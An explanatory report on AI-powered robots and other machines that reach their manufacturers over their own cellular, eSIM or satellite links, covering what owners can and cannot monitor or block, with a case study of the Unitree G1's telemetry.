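# AI devices with their own network connections, and what their owners can no longer see or control

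## What can an owner see and block on its own network?

Many machines that run on AI software, including cars, delivery robots, drones and factory equipment, exchange data with their manufacturers for as long as they are in use. They send telemetry (automatic reports on their state, use and surroundings) and receive over-the-air updates (new software that can change how they behave). Some connect through the internet connection of the home, office or factory where they work. Others carry a modem and a SIM card, which give them an independent connection, meaning one that does not pass through the owner's network.

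Organisations have well-tried methods for monitoring and restricting the devices on their local networks. An owner may lose the information and control these methods ordinarily provide when a device connects through its own modem.

### Four parties

The owner of a device holds legal title to it, and the operator runs it day to day. These are often the same organisation, but if a hospital leases delivery robots, the hospital is the operator and the leasing company is the owner. The manufacturer builds the device, supplies its software and usually runs the servers it reports to. The mobile operator is the telephone company that carries data for a device with a SIM card, and it does not run the device.

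Each of the four can do things the others cannot. Whoever runs the local network, normally the operator, can record and block the traffic that crosses it. An owner that has leased the machine out can recall or sell it, subject to the lease, but may never see its data. The manufacturer can read whatever reaches its servers and can rewrite the software. The mobile operator can cut a device off from its network, but its customer is whoever pays for the subscription, which may well be the manufacturer. This is a simplification, because cloud hosts and maintenance contractors often stand between these parties.

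Owners oversee a device by observing and constraining it. Observing means finding out who the device communicates with, when, how much and, where possible, what it sends. Constraining means blocking or delaying that communication, or disconnecting the device. An office can block a server without knowing what its robot was sending there. It can also log every connection but be unwilling to block one that the robot needs to work.

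Most monitoring and blocking happens at the gateway, the point where a local network meets the internet. In guidance last updated in September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2022), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says a gateway should apply security controls to the data that passes between networks and make that data visible to the organisation.

### From the inventory to the firewall

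An organisation can watch only the devices it knows about, so it first needs an inventory. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) covers the computers that run physical processes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Germany and four other countries. It advises organisations to keep a definitive record of their systems and to find out about every component in the products they buy. It also warns that a radio link can be part of the network's edge even if nobody has recorded it on the network diagram.

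Next, the device joins the network with a password or, better, its own certificate, and the network temporarily assigns it an IP address, which identifies it in the logs. The same address may later go to another device, so the owner needs a record of which device had each address and when. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, explains that without this record, nobody can trace a suspicious log entry to a particular device.

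Administrators then divide the network into segments and decide which segments may exchange data. In the NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate with its own controller but with nothing else in the same zone. The main purpose is to keep an intruder from spreading through the network. Segmentation also makes devices easier to observe, because a robot that shares its segment with forty laptops is much harder to follow than one alone in its segment.

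The first trace of an outside connection usually appears in the log of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. A device typically stores the name of its manufacturer's server and must get the IP address from a DNS server before it can connect. The log shows which IP address looked up which name, and when. The look-up is also a good place to block the connection, because the DNS server can reply that the name does not exist. For simple connected devices, Rose and colleagues suggest a filter that allows only the systems the device needs for secure operation.

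A device can stay out of the DNS log in two ways. It can have a numeric address built into its software, so that it makes no look-up, or it can encrypt its look-ups and send them to a DNS server elsewhere. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation will find the encrypted look-ups difficult to block if they use the same port as secure web pages.

Flow records close part of that gap because they cover connections whether or not a look-up came first. Each record lists a connection's two addresses, its port numbers (which hint at the type of service), its start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. For more detail, an administrator can have a network switch copy every packet to a monitoring machine, which stores the packets or compares them with known attack patterns. The copies take up a lot of storage, and much of what they add to the flow record is now encrypted.

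A firewall restricts the traffic that can pass through it. The Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual (2026) requires gateways to allow only data flows that the organisation has explicitly authorised, and to log attempts to send traffic out as well as the traffic they let through. The simplest firewall rules allow or block a connection based on its addresses and ports, and the NCSC regards such rules as the minimum between zones.

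Rules can also depend on time. The NCSC advises "just-in-time access", in which a supplier's connection exists only while somebody needs it. The owner of an AI-powered machine can use this to delay an update, keeping the path to the update server closed until staff have tried the new version on one unit. A more drastic measure is an isolation plan, a rehearsed procedure for cutting a site or a single supplier off from the network. The NCSC wants organisations to ask, before they approve any connection, whether it will make their system reliant on outside services, because that reliance makes isolation hard later.

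### What encryption hides

Connected devices commonly protect their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS makes the content unreadable to everything between the device and the server, including the owner's gateway. It cannot hide the destination address, which the network needs to deliver the packet, and it does little to hide the size of the content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) states that the size of an encrypted message equals the size of the original plus a small constant.

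For now, the owner can often read the server's name too, because even in TLS 1.3, the current version, the device's opening message normally carries it in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies an extension that encrypts the name, and it has been an internet standard since March 2026. The IP address stays visible, but large hosting companies serve many customers from one address. If a robot used both the extension and encrypted look-ups, its owner might learn only which hosting company it had contacted.

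An owner can sometimes decrypt the traffic. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) covers several techniques, including passive decryption and "break and inspect", where an intermediary decrypts the traffic and examines it on the way. But NIST's announcement, *Now Available*, describes the guide as being for application servers inside an organisation's own data centres, where the organisation runs the server and can arrange access to the keys. A robot uses software written by the manufacturer to report to the manufacturer's server, and the owner normally controls neither. An intermediary in the office would work only if the robot accepted the office's certificate in place of the manufacturer's.

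Encrypted traffic can still reveal much about what a device is doing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in AI-powered robots, cites studies in which the size, timing and volume of encrypted packets revealed when a robot vacuum was cleaning and its household's routines. Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, recorded the encrypted traffic between a robot arm and its controller while the arm carried out four tasks: moving an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. From 200 recordings, their method identified the task correctly 97% of the time. The conditions made identification easier, because the study used one model of arm and the observer knew that only these four tasks could occur.

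McDonald and Bar Or did something similar with language models, which matters for any robot that sends its questions to a remote model. They trained classifiers to identify conversations about money laundering from the size and timing of encrypted replies. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that a classifier could catch 5 to 20% of these conversations without false alarms, even if they made up only one in 10,000. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures that reduce the leak but don't eliminate it.

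An owner is better placed than an eavesdropper to make this kind of inference, because the owner can watch the robot at work and label the traffic accordingly. But the method only recognises activities for which the observer has examples, so an owner cannot use it to find out what an unfamiliar upload contains.

### A delivery robot on the office Wi-Fi

Suppose an office owns a robot that carries parcels between floors and connects it to the office Wi-Fi. Suppose also that the robot sends and receives data as the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, does. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes, encrypted with TLS 1.3, every 300 seconds. The reports covered its battery, joints, orientation and software state. According to Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the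 connections began within seconds of start-up, and a second service handled updates and received commands.

On an ordinary day the office's records of its own robot might contain the following entries.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:01 | Admission | Robot joins the Wi-Fi and receives the address 10.20.0.15 |
| 08:00:02 | DNS log | 10.20.0.15 looks up the manufacturer's report server; reply: 192.0.2.10 |
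| 08:00:03 | Flow record | 10.20.0.15 to 192.0.2.10, 4.5 KB out |
| 08:05:03 | Flow record | 10.20.0.15 to 192.0.2.10, 4.5 KB out |
| 14:20:11 | DNS log | 10.20.0.15 looks up a name that no device has used before; reply: 198.51.100.7 |
| 14:20:12 | Flow record | 10.20.0.15 to 198.51.100.7, 40 MB out |

The office can keep the five-minute reports from leaving the building with one firewall rule that drops everything from 10.20.0.15 to 192.0.2.10. The robot will probably keep trying to connect. The G1 restored its connections within seconds of an interruption, and a robot built like that would fill the log with refused attempts, which would confirm that the rule works. The rule fails if the manufacturer moves the server to another address, so a careful administrator also blocks the server's name in DNS. A better rule allows only the few destinations the robot needs and drops everything else.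 It would have blocked the 14:20 upload, and the office would have learned of the attempt from the refused connection.

Without such a list, the analyst has to look for unusual traffic by comparing each day's destinations with a baseline from previous weeks. This suits a delivery robot, which does much the same thing every day, and the NCSC also finds anomaly detection especially useful where processes are static and repetitive. Here, a new destination and an upload almost nine thousand times the size of a normal report stand out. The analyst can check whether an update ran that afternoon, ask the manufacturer, and block the address until an answer arrives. The records cannot show whether the 40 megabytes held a crash report, a map of the third floor or video of a meeting. A baseline also won't expose anything the robot has been sending since its first day, because that counts as normal.

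Byte counts can help an owner work out what a device is sending even when the traffic is encrypted, as the G1 study illustrates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues read the robot's reports for ten minutes, long enough for two or three, by tapping into its software just before encryption. They also give a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes comes to 1.3 megabytes a day, while a steady 1.03 megabits per second comes to about 11 gigabytes. The difference matters because the researchers, whose lead author works for a robot security firm, suspected that sound and images might leave the robot but could not confirm it. Continuous video would fit within 11 gigabytes a day but not within 1.3 megabytes. A single day of flow records from an ordinary gateway would show which figure is right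 without decrypting anything.

### The same robot with a SIM card

If the manufacturer fits the robot with a modem and a SIM card, its reports and uploads can travel over the mobile network, while the robot still uses the Wi-Fi to call the lift. Only the first of the six entries in the table then remains. For the reports and uploads, the office's DNS server receives no look-up, the gateway has no flow to record, and the monitoring machine gets no packets to copy. The firewall rule is still in force, but no traffic reaches it.

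The remaining records look normal. They show a robot that joins the network each morning, exchanges a few bytes with the lift and contacts nobody outside, and a robot with no outside connection would leave the same records. The firewall log can also show a successful block while the robot is still sending its reports. This happens if the robot has both Wi-Fi and a modem, and its software switches to the modem whenever the Wi-Fi route fails. The office's rule then only moves the reports to a link the office can't see. Whether a given model does this depends on its design, and the owner can't tell from the gateway's records.

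All of these tools except the inventory work only if the traffic crosses a point the owner controls. The Australian Signals Directorate says government gateways became the default place for security measures because they "controlled all traffic" between the internal network and the internet. In its updated guidance, the Directorate acknowledges that in many cases this is no longer true, and warns that "unseen traffic is unmanaged risk." The guidance is about cloud services and changing user behaviour rather than robots with their own modems, but it states the principle in general terms.

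The agency's answer is to spread the controls over several points, closer to users, devices and applications, and to collect trustworthy records from each. That works for an organisation that runs those points or has a contract with whoever does. Somebody could also log or block the robot's mobile traffic in the robot's own software, on the mobile operator's network or on the manufacturer's servers. The office runs none of these, so it can see or restrict the traffic there only as far as the manufacturer or the mobile operator allows.

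## How does a device with its own modem go around that network?

The office's delivery robot can send its status report over a mobile network, much as a phone sends a photograph. The robot's main computer writes the 4.5-kilobyte report, encrypts it with TLS and passes it to a cellular module, a component with its own modem, processor and firmware. The report then travels by radio to a mast, through the mobile operator's core network (the computers that admit devices and route their data) and across the internet to the manufacturer's servers.

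*Guide to LTE Security* (Cichonski, Franklin and Bartock, 2017) explains how the process works in 4G (LTE) networks. 5G renames most of the components but follows much the same order.

### From the robot to the manufacturer's servers

When somebody switches the robot on, the module starts up separately from the main computer and searches for a mobile network. Its firmware and SIM settings determine which network it picks, and the office's Wi-Fi settings don't affect this. Cars work similarly. Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025) write in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* that the manufacturer defines how a car selects its network and that its users can hardly influence this.

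The SIM then has to prove that it belongs to a valid subscription. Before anyone receives the SIM, the mobile operator stores a secret key in it and keeps a copy in its own subscriber database. Neither copy should ever leave its place, so the proof has to work without sending the key:

1. The module sends the SIM's identity number.
2. The mobile operator generates a random number. From this number and the key, it calculates a token and an expected answer.
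3. It sends the random number and the token to the SIM, but keeps the expected answer.
4. The SIM uses its own copy of the key to check the token, which proves that the network is genuine, and to calculate an answer from the random number.
5. The module returns the answer. If it matches the expected one, the network lets the module in.

Cichonski and colleagues point out that this authenticates the SIM, but not the user or the device. The mobile operator admits a subscription without needing to know that the SIM is in a robot or who owns the robot. The office decides whether to admit the robot to its Wi-Fi when it issues a password or certificate, but the mobile operator and whoever pays for the subscription decide whether the robot can use the mobile network.

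While the module registers, the core network records roughly where the module is, can check its serial number against a list of barred equipment, and gives it an IP address. The mobile operator assigns that address, so it never appears in the office's admission log.

The module also specifies an access point name (APN), the setting that determines which network the mobile operator delivers the data to. A standard APN leads to the public internet, and a private one to a single customer's own network. *Optimizing roaming experience with geolocated IPs*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists connected vehicles and drones among the devices that use private APNs. If the robot's manufacturer were the customer, the reports could reach it without crossing the public internet. The APN could direct them to the office's network instead, but only if the office had the contract.

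The robot sends the report by radio to the mobile operator's mast. The operator may encrypt this radio link, although the 4G standard makes this optional for user data, and that encryption ends at the mast. The robot's own TLS encryption continues to the manufacturer's server. From the mast, the report travels to the core network, often over a long distance, and leaves it through a packet gateway, which acts as the robot's router.

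The robot's traffic goes through the mobile operator's packet gateway instead of the office's gateway. There, the operator can record which addresses the robot contacts and how many bytes it sends, and can block one destination or the whole connection. The robot normally looks up the server's name over the same route, so the operator also holds any DNS log. The records described earlier can therefore still exist, but they belong to a company that may have no contract with the office.

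Commands and updates come back the same way. A 4G network keeps a default connection open for each device it has admitted, so the manufacturer can exchange data with the robot whenever it is on and in range.

A device can also use its mobile and Wi-Fi connections at the same time, as Bitsikas and colleagues observed in tests of two Teslas, a 2024 Model 3 and a Cybertruck. This may mislead an owner more than a device that never joins the Wi-Fi, because the gateway's log shows some traffic to the manufacturer but not the traffic sent over the mobile network.

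### Roaming

The SIM in a machine often comes from another country. Suppose a robot in a Manchester office has a Spanish SIM. Its module connects to a British network, called the visited network. The British operator doesn't have the SIM's key, so it needs the Spanish home operator to authorise the connection. It then usually forwards the robot's data to Spain, where it enters the internet. If the manufacturer's server were also in Manchester, the data would travel to Spain and back to reach it.

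This arrangement is called home-routed roaming. It is the default even in 5G networks because home operators don't want to reveal their customers' charging information to a foreign company, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for Global Cellular Connectivity* (Vomhoff, Jang and colleagues, 2024). At least three companies take part: the visited operator, the home operator and a carrier that connects them.

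Roaming lets a manufacturer use one contract to cover every country where it sells its products. *Where Things Roam* (Lutu, Jun and colleagues, 2020) studied a platform that supplied roaming SIMs to makers of connected machines. Over 11 days in 2018, the platform's Spanish SIMs were active in 77 countries. The study also classified 10.1 million of the 39.6 million devices on a large European mobile operator's network as machines, and three-quarters of those were roaming from abroad. The figures are old, and many of the machines were simple ones such as energy meters, but the figures show that a foreign SIM in a machine is not unusual. Simbase, which sells SIMs for machines, states in its guide *Data Roaming for IoT SIM Cards* that all its SIMs roam permanently, even in their home country.

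Home routing is slow over long distances. Deutsche Telekom's *Extremely fast data roaming for mission-critical IOT/M2M solutions*, which advertises a faster alternative, puts the delay at 300 to 500 milliseconds when the home operator is on another continent. That hardly matters for a status report, but it would matter to somebody steering a robot remotely. The visited operator can instead send the data straight to the internet, which is called local breakout, or a SIM provider can run internet exits in several regions. According to Vomhoff and colleagues, emnify, a provider for connected machines, has seven exit regions, all in Amazon's cloud. A regional exit may still be in a different country from the device. Cloudflare mentions that data from a device in France might enter the internet in Britain.

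Customers can find it hard to tell where their data goes. Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025), in *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, bought mobile plans from 25 providers, most of them aimed at travellers, and tested them on phones in the United States. Ten gave the phone an internet address in another country. Data on a plan from Holafly, an Irish company, went through China Mobile's network. Machines use different contracts, so the proportion may be different for them, but the routing works the same way.

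Roaming also makes it harder to get local help. A British mobile operator may see only that a customer of a Spanish operator has connected to its network. *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem* (2024) describes this problem for a large seller of travel plans, whose customers look to the visited operator like ordinary customers of whichever operator issued the SIM. Lutu and colleagues had to develop a method that uses APNs, hardware and traffic to tell roaming machines from roaming phones. They note that GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, recommends that home operators share identifying details of such machines. The office could ask a British operator to block its robot, but the operator would have no contract with the office and might not be able to find the robot without the SIM's number.

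### Who can see the traffic and who can stop it

The table follows the report through the network and lists what each party can technically see or do, which may be more than it does in practice. It assumes that the robot is roaming with home routing, that the manufacturer holds the SIM contract and that the robot's main computer encrypts the report with TLS.

| | Cellular module | Visited mobile operator | Home mobile operator | Manufacturer | Owner (the office) |
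|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | SIM and module numbers | SIM and module numbers | SIM and module numbers; name of the customer | Robot's serial number; SIM number | Robot's serial number; often not the SIM number |
| Location | Nearby masts | Mast in use | Visited network and approximate area | Whatever the robot or the SIM provider reports | Only by finding the robot |
| Destination | Yes | Yes, if it inspects the packets | Yes | Yes | No |
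| Volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can cut the link? | Yes, through its firmware | Yes, by refusing the SIM | Yes, by blocking the SIM | Yes, through the robot's software or the SIM contract | Only by switching the robot off or keeping it out of range |

The office still has physical possession of the robot and can switch it off, but then nobody delivers the parcels. Whether the office can disable the modem and keep the robot working depends on the robot's design.

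Whoever holds the SIM contract gets much of the information and control that the device's owner lacks. To find out what resellers can see, Motallebighomi and colleagues signed up with two companies that supply eSIM plans for resale. Each asked only for an email address and a means of payment. Both let the researchers check the status of the plans on their own test phones and suspend them. One, Telnyx, which also serves connected machines, showed an estimated location for each phone, in some cases within half a mile of the true position. If the robot's manufacturer has an account like this, it can look up the robot's estimated location without the robot reporting it. The office could do the same if the subscription were in its name.

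Outsiders have few ways to check what happens inside a mobile network. Gegenhuber (2026), in *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure*, describes these networks as "among the least transparent and least independently measurable components" of the internet. Gegenhuber's platform lets researchers keep a SIM in one country and use it with a modem in another to test how operators treat roaming customers. This works with a SIM that the researchers control, so it wouldn't tell the office what a sealed robot is sending.

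Mobile networks offer some protection against strangers who listen in by radio. In 5G, operators can encrypt the SIM's permanent identity so that only the home operator can decrypt it. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, note that this encryption is optional and that the SIM's country and home operator remain readable. It helps the office by making the robot harder for outsiders to track, but it doesn't let the office see the robot's traffic.

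### The module is a computer too

An owner who examines only the robot's main software will miss the module, which can also communicate. The module has its own operating system and, according to the manufacturer Telit, potentially millions of lines of code. Telit's paper *Critical Internet of Things* (2023) calls it a "communication computer". Telit competes with the Chinese module makers that the paper criticises, so its warnings about them serve its own interests. The paper's description of how updates work is more useful here because it also applies to Telit's products.

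The paper describes two ways to update a module. The module maker can give the new firmware to the equipment manufacturer, which installs it remotely, or it can run the updates from its own servers with the manufacturer's agreement. The second method requires a link between the machine and the module maker, and Telit says it gives the module maker "significant visibility" into its customers' fleets. The robot could therefore have a legitimate connection to a company the office has never heard of.

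Telit also says a module maker could technically locate or disable machines through its firmware. It cites a November 2022 notice in which the Chinese company Quectel announced firmware that would stop its modules from working in Russia or Iran, in line with embargoes. The notice, as Telit describes it, is evidence that a module maker can restrict where its modules work, but not that one has secretly disabled a customer's machines.

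Both Teslas that Bitsikas and colleagues tested had Quectel modules. The researchers reported security weaknesses to Tesla, which replied that some of them might be in components from Quectel or the chipmaker Qualcomm. Even a manufacturer that writes much of its own software may depend on suppliers to explain or fix its modem's behavior.

The SIM can also run small programs, some of which can start a connection. Motallebighomi and colleagues recorded the exchanges between an iPhone and several travel eSIMs. One eSIM opened a data channel to an address in Singapore without the user doing anything. The researchers suggest that it was checking the phone's status or network settings, but they did not establish the purpose. eSIM software also needs updates. *Two billion eSIMs receive crucial security patch* (Cimpanu, 2025) reported that mobile operators were receiving fixes for weaknesses in one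 supplier's software, which more than two billion eSIMs used.

### Whose subscription is it?

An owner can at least try to remove or replace an ordinary SIM card. Many manufacturers now build in an eSIM, whose subscription can be changed remotely, but often not by the machine's owner. The Teslas came with an eSIM. They also had a slot for an ordinary SIM, but defaulted to the eSIM unless somebody changed the configuration with Tesla's service software. The researchers had chosen Tesla partly because its cars give more access to such settings than most others.

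GSMA's *SGP.31 v1.3* (2026), an industry standard for the design of eSIMs in connected machines, lists the "subscriber", who holds the subscription, and the "end user", who uses the device, as separate roles. For a robot with prearranged service, the manufacturer is normally the subscriber and the office is the end user. GSMA's *Connected Doesn't Mean Protected* (2025), a short guide for executives, lists eight kinds of company that share responsibility for the security of connected machines. The list includes the device manufacturer, the module maker and the mobile operator, but not the device's owner.

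Who can change a device's mobile subscription depends on which eSIM standard the device uses. A 2014 standard for machines left the mobile operator or its SIM supplier in charge, and a 2016 standard for consumer devices let the user download a new plan (Hatton, 2025). A third standard, unveiled in 2023 for connected machines, adds a remote manager, a service that can switch a whole fleet of devices to new plans. An industry expert quoted in the trade magazine IoT Now (2025) says this service is meant mainly for device makers and providers of connected services. In Onomondo's interview *Building eSIM IoT inside the SGP.32 working group with Said Gharout*, Gharout says that the eSIM's owner or the business using it can also issue the commands. The standard thus allows owners to take control, but an office would still need the manufacturer to hand over the right to manage the eSIM.

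Some owners already have that control over a mobile connection. A factory that buys a mobile router and inserts its own SIM chooses the service, receives the bill and can cancel. It can often get usage records from the mobile operator too.

### Routes without an ordinary mobile connection

A device without a standard mobile modem can still bypass the owner's network by using low-power wide-area radio, a direct satellite link or a relay through other people's phones. All three are in commercial use in 2026, though they suit different amounts of data.

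Low-power wide-area radio sends small messages over several kilometres and uses so little energy that a battery can last for years. Some versions, such as NB-IoT and LTE-M, run on mobile networks and use SIMs, so most of the table applies to them as well. They can also carry data that is not in internet packets. GSMA explains that when such a device roams, the data can go back to the home network, which then delivers it to the customer's server. LoRaWAN, another widely used system, needs no SIM and sends its messages through radio gateways that anybody can install. A farm that runs its own LoRaWAN gateway can log and block the traffic there, but not the traffic of a device that uses somebody else's gateway. One LoRaWAN message holds at most about 240 bytes, so the robot's status report would need around twenty of them, and sending video would be impractical.

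Satellite links range from short-message services, such as Iridium's, to Starlink's broadband, which can handle video. The satellite company can see and cut the connection much as a mobile operator can. Most of these links need a clear view of the sky, so they are practical for ships, drones and farm machinery, but not for a robot that works indoors.

The third route uses devices that belong to bystanders. In Apple's Find My network, a lost item sends out a short Bluetooth signal. A passing iPhone detects the signal, encrypts its own location and uploads that location for the item's owner to retrieve. The iPhone's owner notices nothing and can't read the report. If the iPhone is on the office Wi-Fi, the report crosses the office's gateway, but as encrypted traffic from a phone. Amazon's Sidewalk, launched in the United States in 2021, does something similar with speakers and cameras in people's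 homes, and can carry small amounts of data from other companies' devices. These relays are far too slow for recordings, but they can carry a location or a short alert, which needs only a few bytes.

### "Out-of-band" has two meanings

Network engineers might describe the robot's mobile link as "out-of-band", because it runs outside the network that carries the office's ordinary traffic. In data centres, the term usually refers to a tool that the servers' operator has set up for its own use. Many servers contain a small management computer with its own network port. Administrators connect these ports to a separate network so they can restart a server when its main software or the ordinary network has failed. Some sites add a mobile modem in case the building loses its internet connection.

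The hardware may be almost identical to the robot's, including the module and the SIM. But the data centre's operator chose to install the second channel, holds its passwords and SIM contract, and can log or disconnect it, while the manufacturer has all of these powers over the robot's channel. A buyer who sees "out-of-band management" in a product description should ask whose name is on the SIM contract and who receives the logs.

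## What does AI add, and which AI devices have their own connections?

The Chinese company AGIBOT sells a humanoid robot, the A3, that can reach the internet without its owner's Wi-Fi. AGIBOT markets the 173-centimetre robot mainly for stage shows and other entertainment. Its product page lists 5G as standard, with an eSIM and a slot for an ordinary SIM card. The robot uses different types of cellular module inside and outside China. In the manual, AGIBOT (2026) also lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, GPS, two cameras, eight microphones and support for over-the-air updates. AGIBOT also advertises 5G with eSIM and physical SIM for a second model, the A3 Ultra, which its online shop shows in a hotel reception scene.

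Putting a SIM from the owner's own contract in the card slot could give the owner the kind of control that a factory has over its mobile router. But AGIBOT doesn't say on the product page who holds the eSIM's subscription, or whether the robot stops using the eSIM once a card is in the slot. A buyer would need to know both before relying on the slot for control.

Mobile operators have started to sell plans for such machines. In September 2026 the humanoid maker Leju launched one with Anhui Telecom and the equipment maker Huawei. The standard version costs 599 yuan and includes 200 gigabytes of uploads at up to 300 megabits per second, enough for about 110 hours of high-definition video at 4 megabits per second. For 999 yuan, the customer gets 500 gigabytes at up to 500 megabits per second. The local news report *全球首张具身机器人专用SIM卡诞生* (金 and 王, 2026) gives these plan terms but not the billing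 period. The partners also promise priority on the network and a delay of 20 milliseconds, 95% of the time.

*除了不能打电话，人形机器人越来越像手机了* (2026), a Chinese business commentary by 字母榜, argues for a special plan for robots because phones mostly download, while a working robot has to upload video and sensor readings, and a remote operator needs a connection with little delay. It also notes that SIM cards in robots are not new, and mentions cleaning robots from Kärcher and delivery robots from Ona.

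Leju has been open about using the connection to collect training data. At the launch, several of its Kuafu robots patrolled eight routes in a business park. According to 金 and 王, data from such work can go back to Leju in real time, and Leju cleans it, labels it and trains its models on it. Their article, which reads like a press release, presents this as a benefit but leaves open whether a customer who buys the plan can refuse.

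Many AI robots still have no listed cellular modem. Unitree, a well-known Chinese maker, sold 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, according to the prospectus cited in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unitree lists Wi-Fi and Bluetooth for its G1 humanoid, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by CIIRC, a Czech university institute. Built-in SIMs are more common in wearables. In *聚力产业生态 共启eSIM繁荣未来*, a presentation for the operator China Mobile, Sun (2026) counted 86 watches and 13 phones with eSIMs and said other types of device lagged behind.

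An operator can sometimes still monitor a device that has its own modem. *5 Unexpected Devices That Can Run On A 5G Network* (Adorno, 2026) describes drones that Nokia offers to industries such as mining and construction, which connect through private 5G networks. A mining company that runs its own 5G network can log and block the drones' traffic, so these drones have a modem but no independent connection. The article's other examples include the Apple Watch and a Microsoft laptop that takes a SIM or an eSIM. A watch's wearer normally chooses the mobile plan and can cancel it, but the wearer's employer can't, even if the watch is in the office all day. Driver-assistance systems normally share the car's modem, and the manufacturer usually arranges the subscription.

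### What AI changes

Much of the concern about these connections would apply to the same machines without AI. A simple security camera can send recordings to its manufacturer, and an ordinary router can receive an update its owner never approved. Some of the remedies depend on what AI adds, so this section considers that separately.

AI-powered robots tend to carry more sensors than simpler machines. AI also gives manufacturers a reason to collect footage of a robot at work even when nothing has gone wrong, because the footage can train the next model. Leju's plan is an example.

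Software that can interpret what it records also makes uploads harder to notice. An hour of conversation takes up about 5 megabytes as phone-quality audio, but only roughly 50 kilobytes if the robot turns the speech into text first. An analyst looking for unusually large uploads would probably find the audio but miss the text, which may well be more useful to whoever receives it.

Some devices run their AI models on board, while others send each request to a remote server. Chen (2026), presenting for the operator China Unicom, describes a platform that connects manufacturers' devices to more than 100 models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and measures how much each device uses them. An operator that only carries a device's encrypted data can't read it, but one that also runs the model service may be able to read the requests, because the service has to process them.

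Many devices without AI also stop working when their server is unavailable. But a robot that relies on a remote model to interpret its camera images has to send those images out, so the owner can't block the upload and keep the function. This dependence is a design choice, and AI can also reduce it. CIIRC recommends running speech and vision models on a computer inside the owner's network, and cites a study that compared this approach with cloud processing on a G1. A robot set up that way needs the outside connection less than a simpler machine that depends on its manufacturer's cloud.

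AI makes updates harder to check. With conventional software, the manufacturer's engineers can compare two versions line by line and list the changes, even if the owner sees only a short summary. An update to a neural network replaces a large set of numbers, and the engineers can't tell from those numbers how the robot will behave in a given room, so they have to test it. The robot looks the same afterwards and its menus may be identical, so a careful owner has to test it too.

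If the model runs on a remote server, the manufacturer can replace it without sending the robot anything. The version number on the robot stays the same and no download appears in the owner's logs. The owner can't hold back the update until staff have tried it on one unit, as they could with software on the device. To prevent or detect such a change, the owner would need a contract that fixes the model version, or regular tests of the robot's behaviour.

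People can also control these machines from a distance. In the A3's manual, AGIBOT tells remote operators to monitor the robot and its surroundings in real time, and warns that network interruptions, delays or intrusion can disrupt control. Remote control is much older than modern AI, and a crane or a simple drone raises the same questions about who is operating it and what they can see. But when a robot sometimes acts on its own, people in the room may not know whether software or a person is moving it. The robot also sends the operator's view of the room out of the building over the same link as the telemetry.

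The difference that depends most on AI is predictability. A conventional factory arm repeats a programmed path, so an engineer can describe nearly everything it will do. A robot with a learned model acts on what its cameras show and what people say to it, and because no specification can list all the combinations, nobody can fully predict its actions from one. The difference is one of degree, since conventional software also surprises its makers and an AI camera that only counts visitors is fairly predictable.

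An unpredictable robot also makes network monitoring less effective. The office's delivery robot was easy to monitor because it did much the same thing every day, so a connection to a new server stood out. A general-purpose robot may have good reasons to contact new servers. According to 字母榜, the head of the robot maker Qiyuan says developers have connected its small humanoid to restaurant apps so that it can order food. The logs of such a robot would contain many unexpected but harmless connections. Its owner would therefore need more detailed records than the owner of a simple machine, but would have fewer of them if the robot used its own connection.

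### What one humanoid sent home

The most detailed public evidence on what a humanoid robot sends to its manufacturer comes from the two 2025 papers on the Unitree G1. The G1 sends reports every five minutes, and these were the model for the office's delivery robot. The researchers took a G1 apart, copied its files, analysed its programs and watched its connections while it ran. On 9 September 2025, they recorded ten minutes of unencrypted data from two of those connections.

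The sample report in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* includes the voltage of each battery cell, the tilt of the body, the position and temperature of the motors, processor load and a list of running services. It contains no sound, images or maps, although the paper's summary describes telemetry "including audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data".

The researchers had reason to suspect that the robot was sending sound and video out of the building. Inside it, they found more than 40 active data streams, including sound from the microphones, video from the camera and measurements from a laser scanner. They also found an Amazon software library for streaming video to the cloud. The robot therefore had the parts it would need to send both out, but in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they could not confirm that it did.

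The report schedule and the data rate in the longer paper are hard to reconcile. The paper also gives a count of the bytes sent, and the table converts all three figures for the main server to the same units.

| Figure in the study | Average rate | In ten minutes | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4.6 KB message every 300 seconds | 0.12 kbit/s | 9 KB | 1.3 MB |
| 187,378 bytes counted during the capture | 2.5 kbit/s | 187 KB | 27 MB |
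| "Approximately 1.03 Mbps" | 1,030 kbit/s | 77 MB | 11 GB |

The last two rows describe the same ten minutes but differ by a factor of about 400. For the second server, the study's figures of 27,301 bytes and 0.39 megabits per second differ by a factor of about 1,000. The byte counts are more believable because they better match the message schedule and a count leaves less room for interpretation than a rate.

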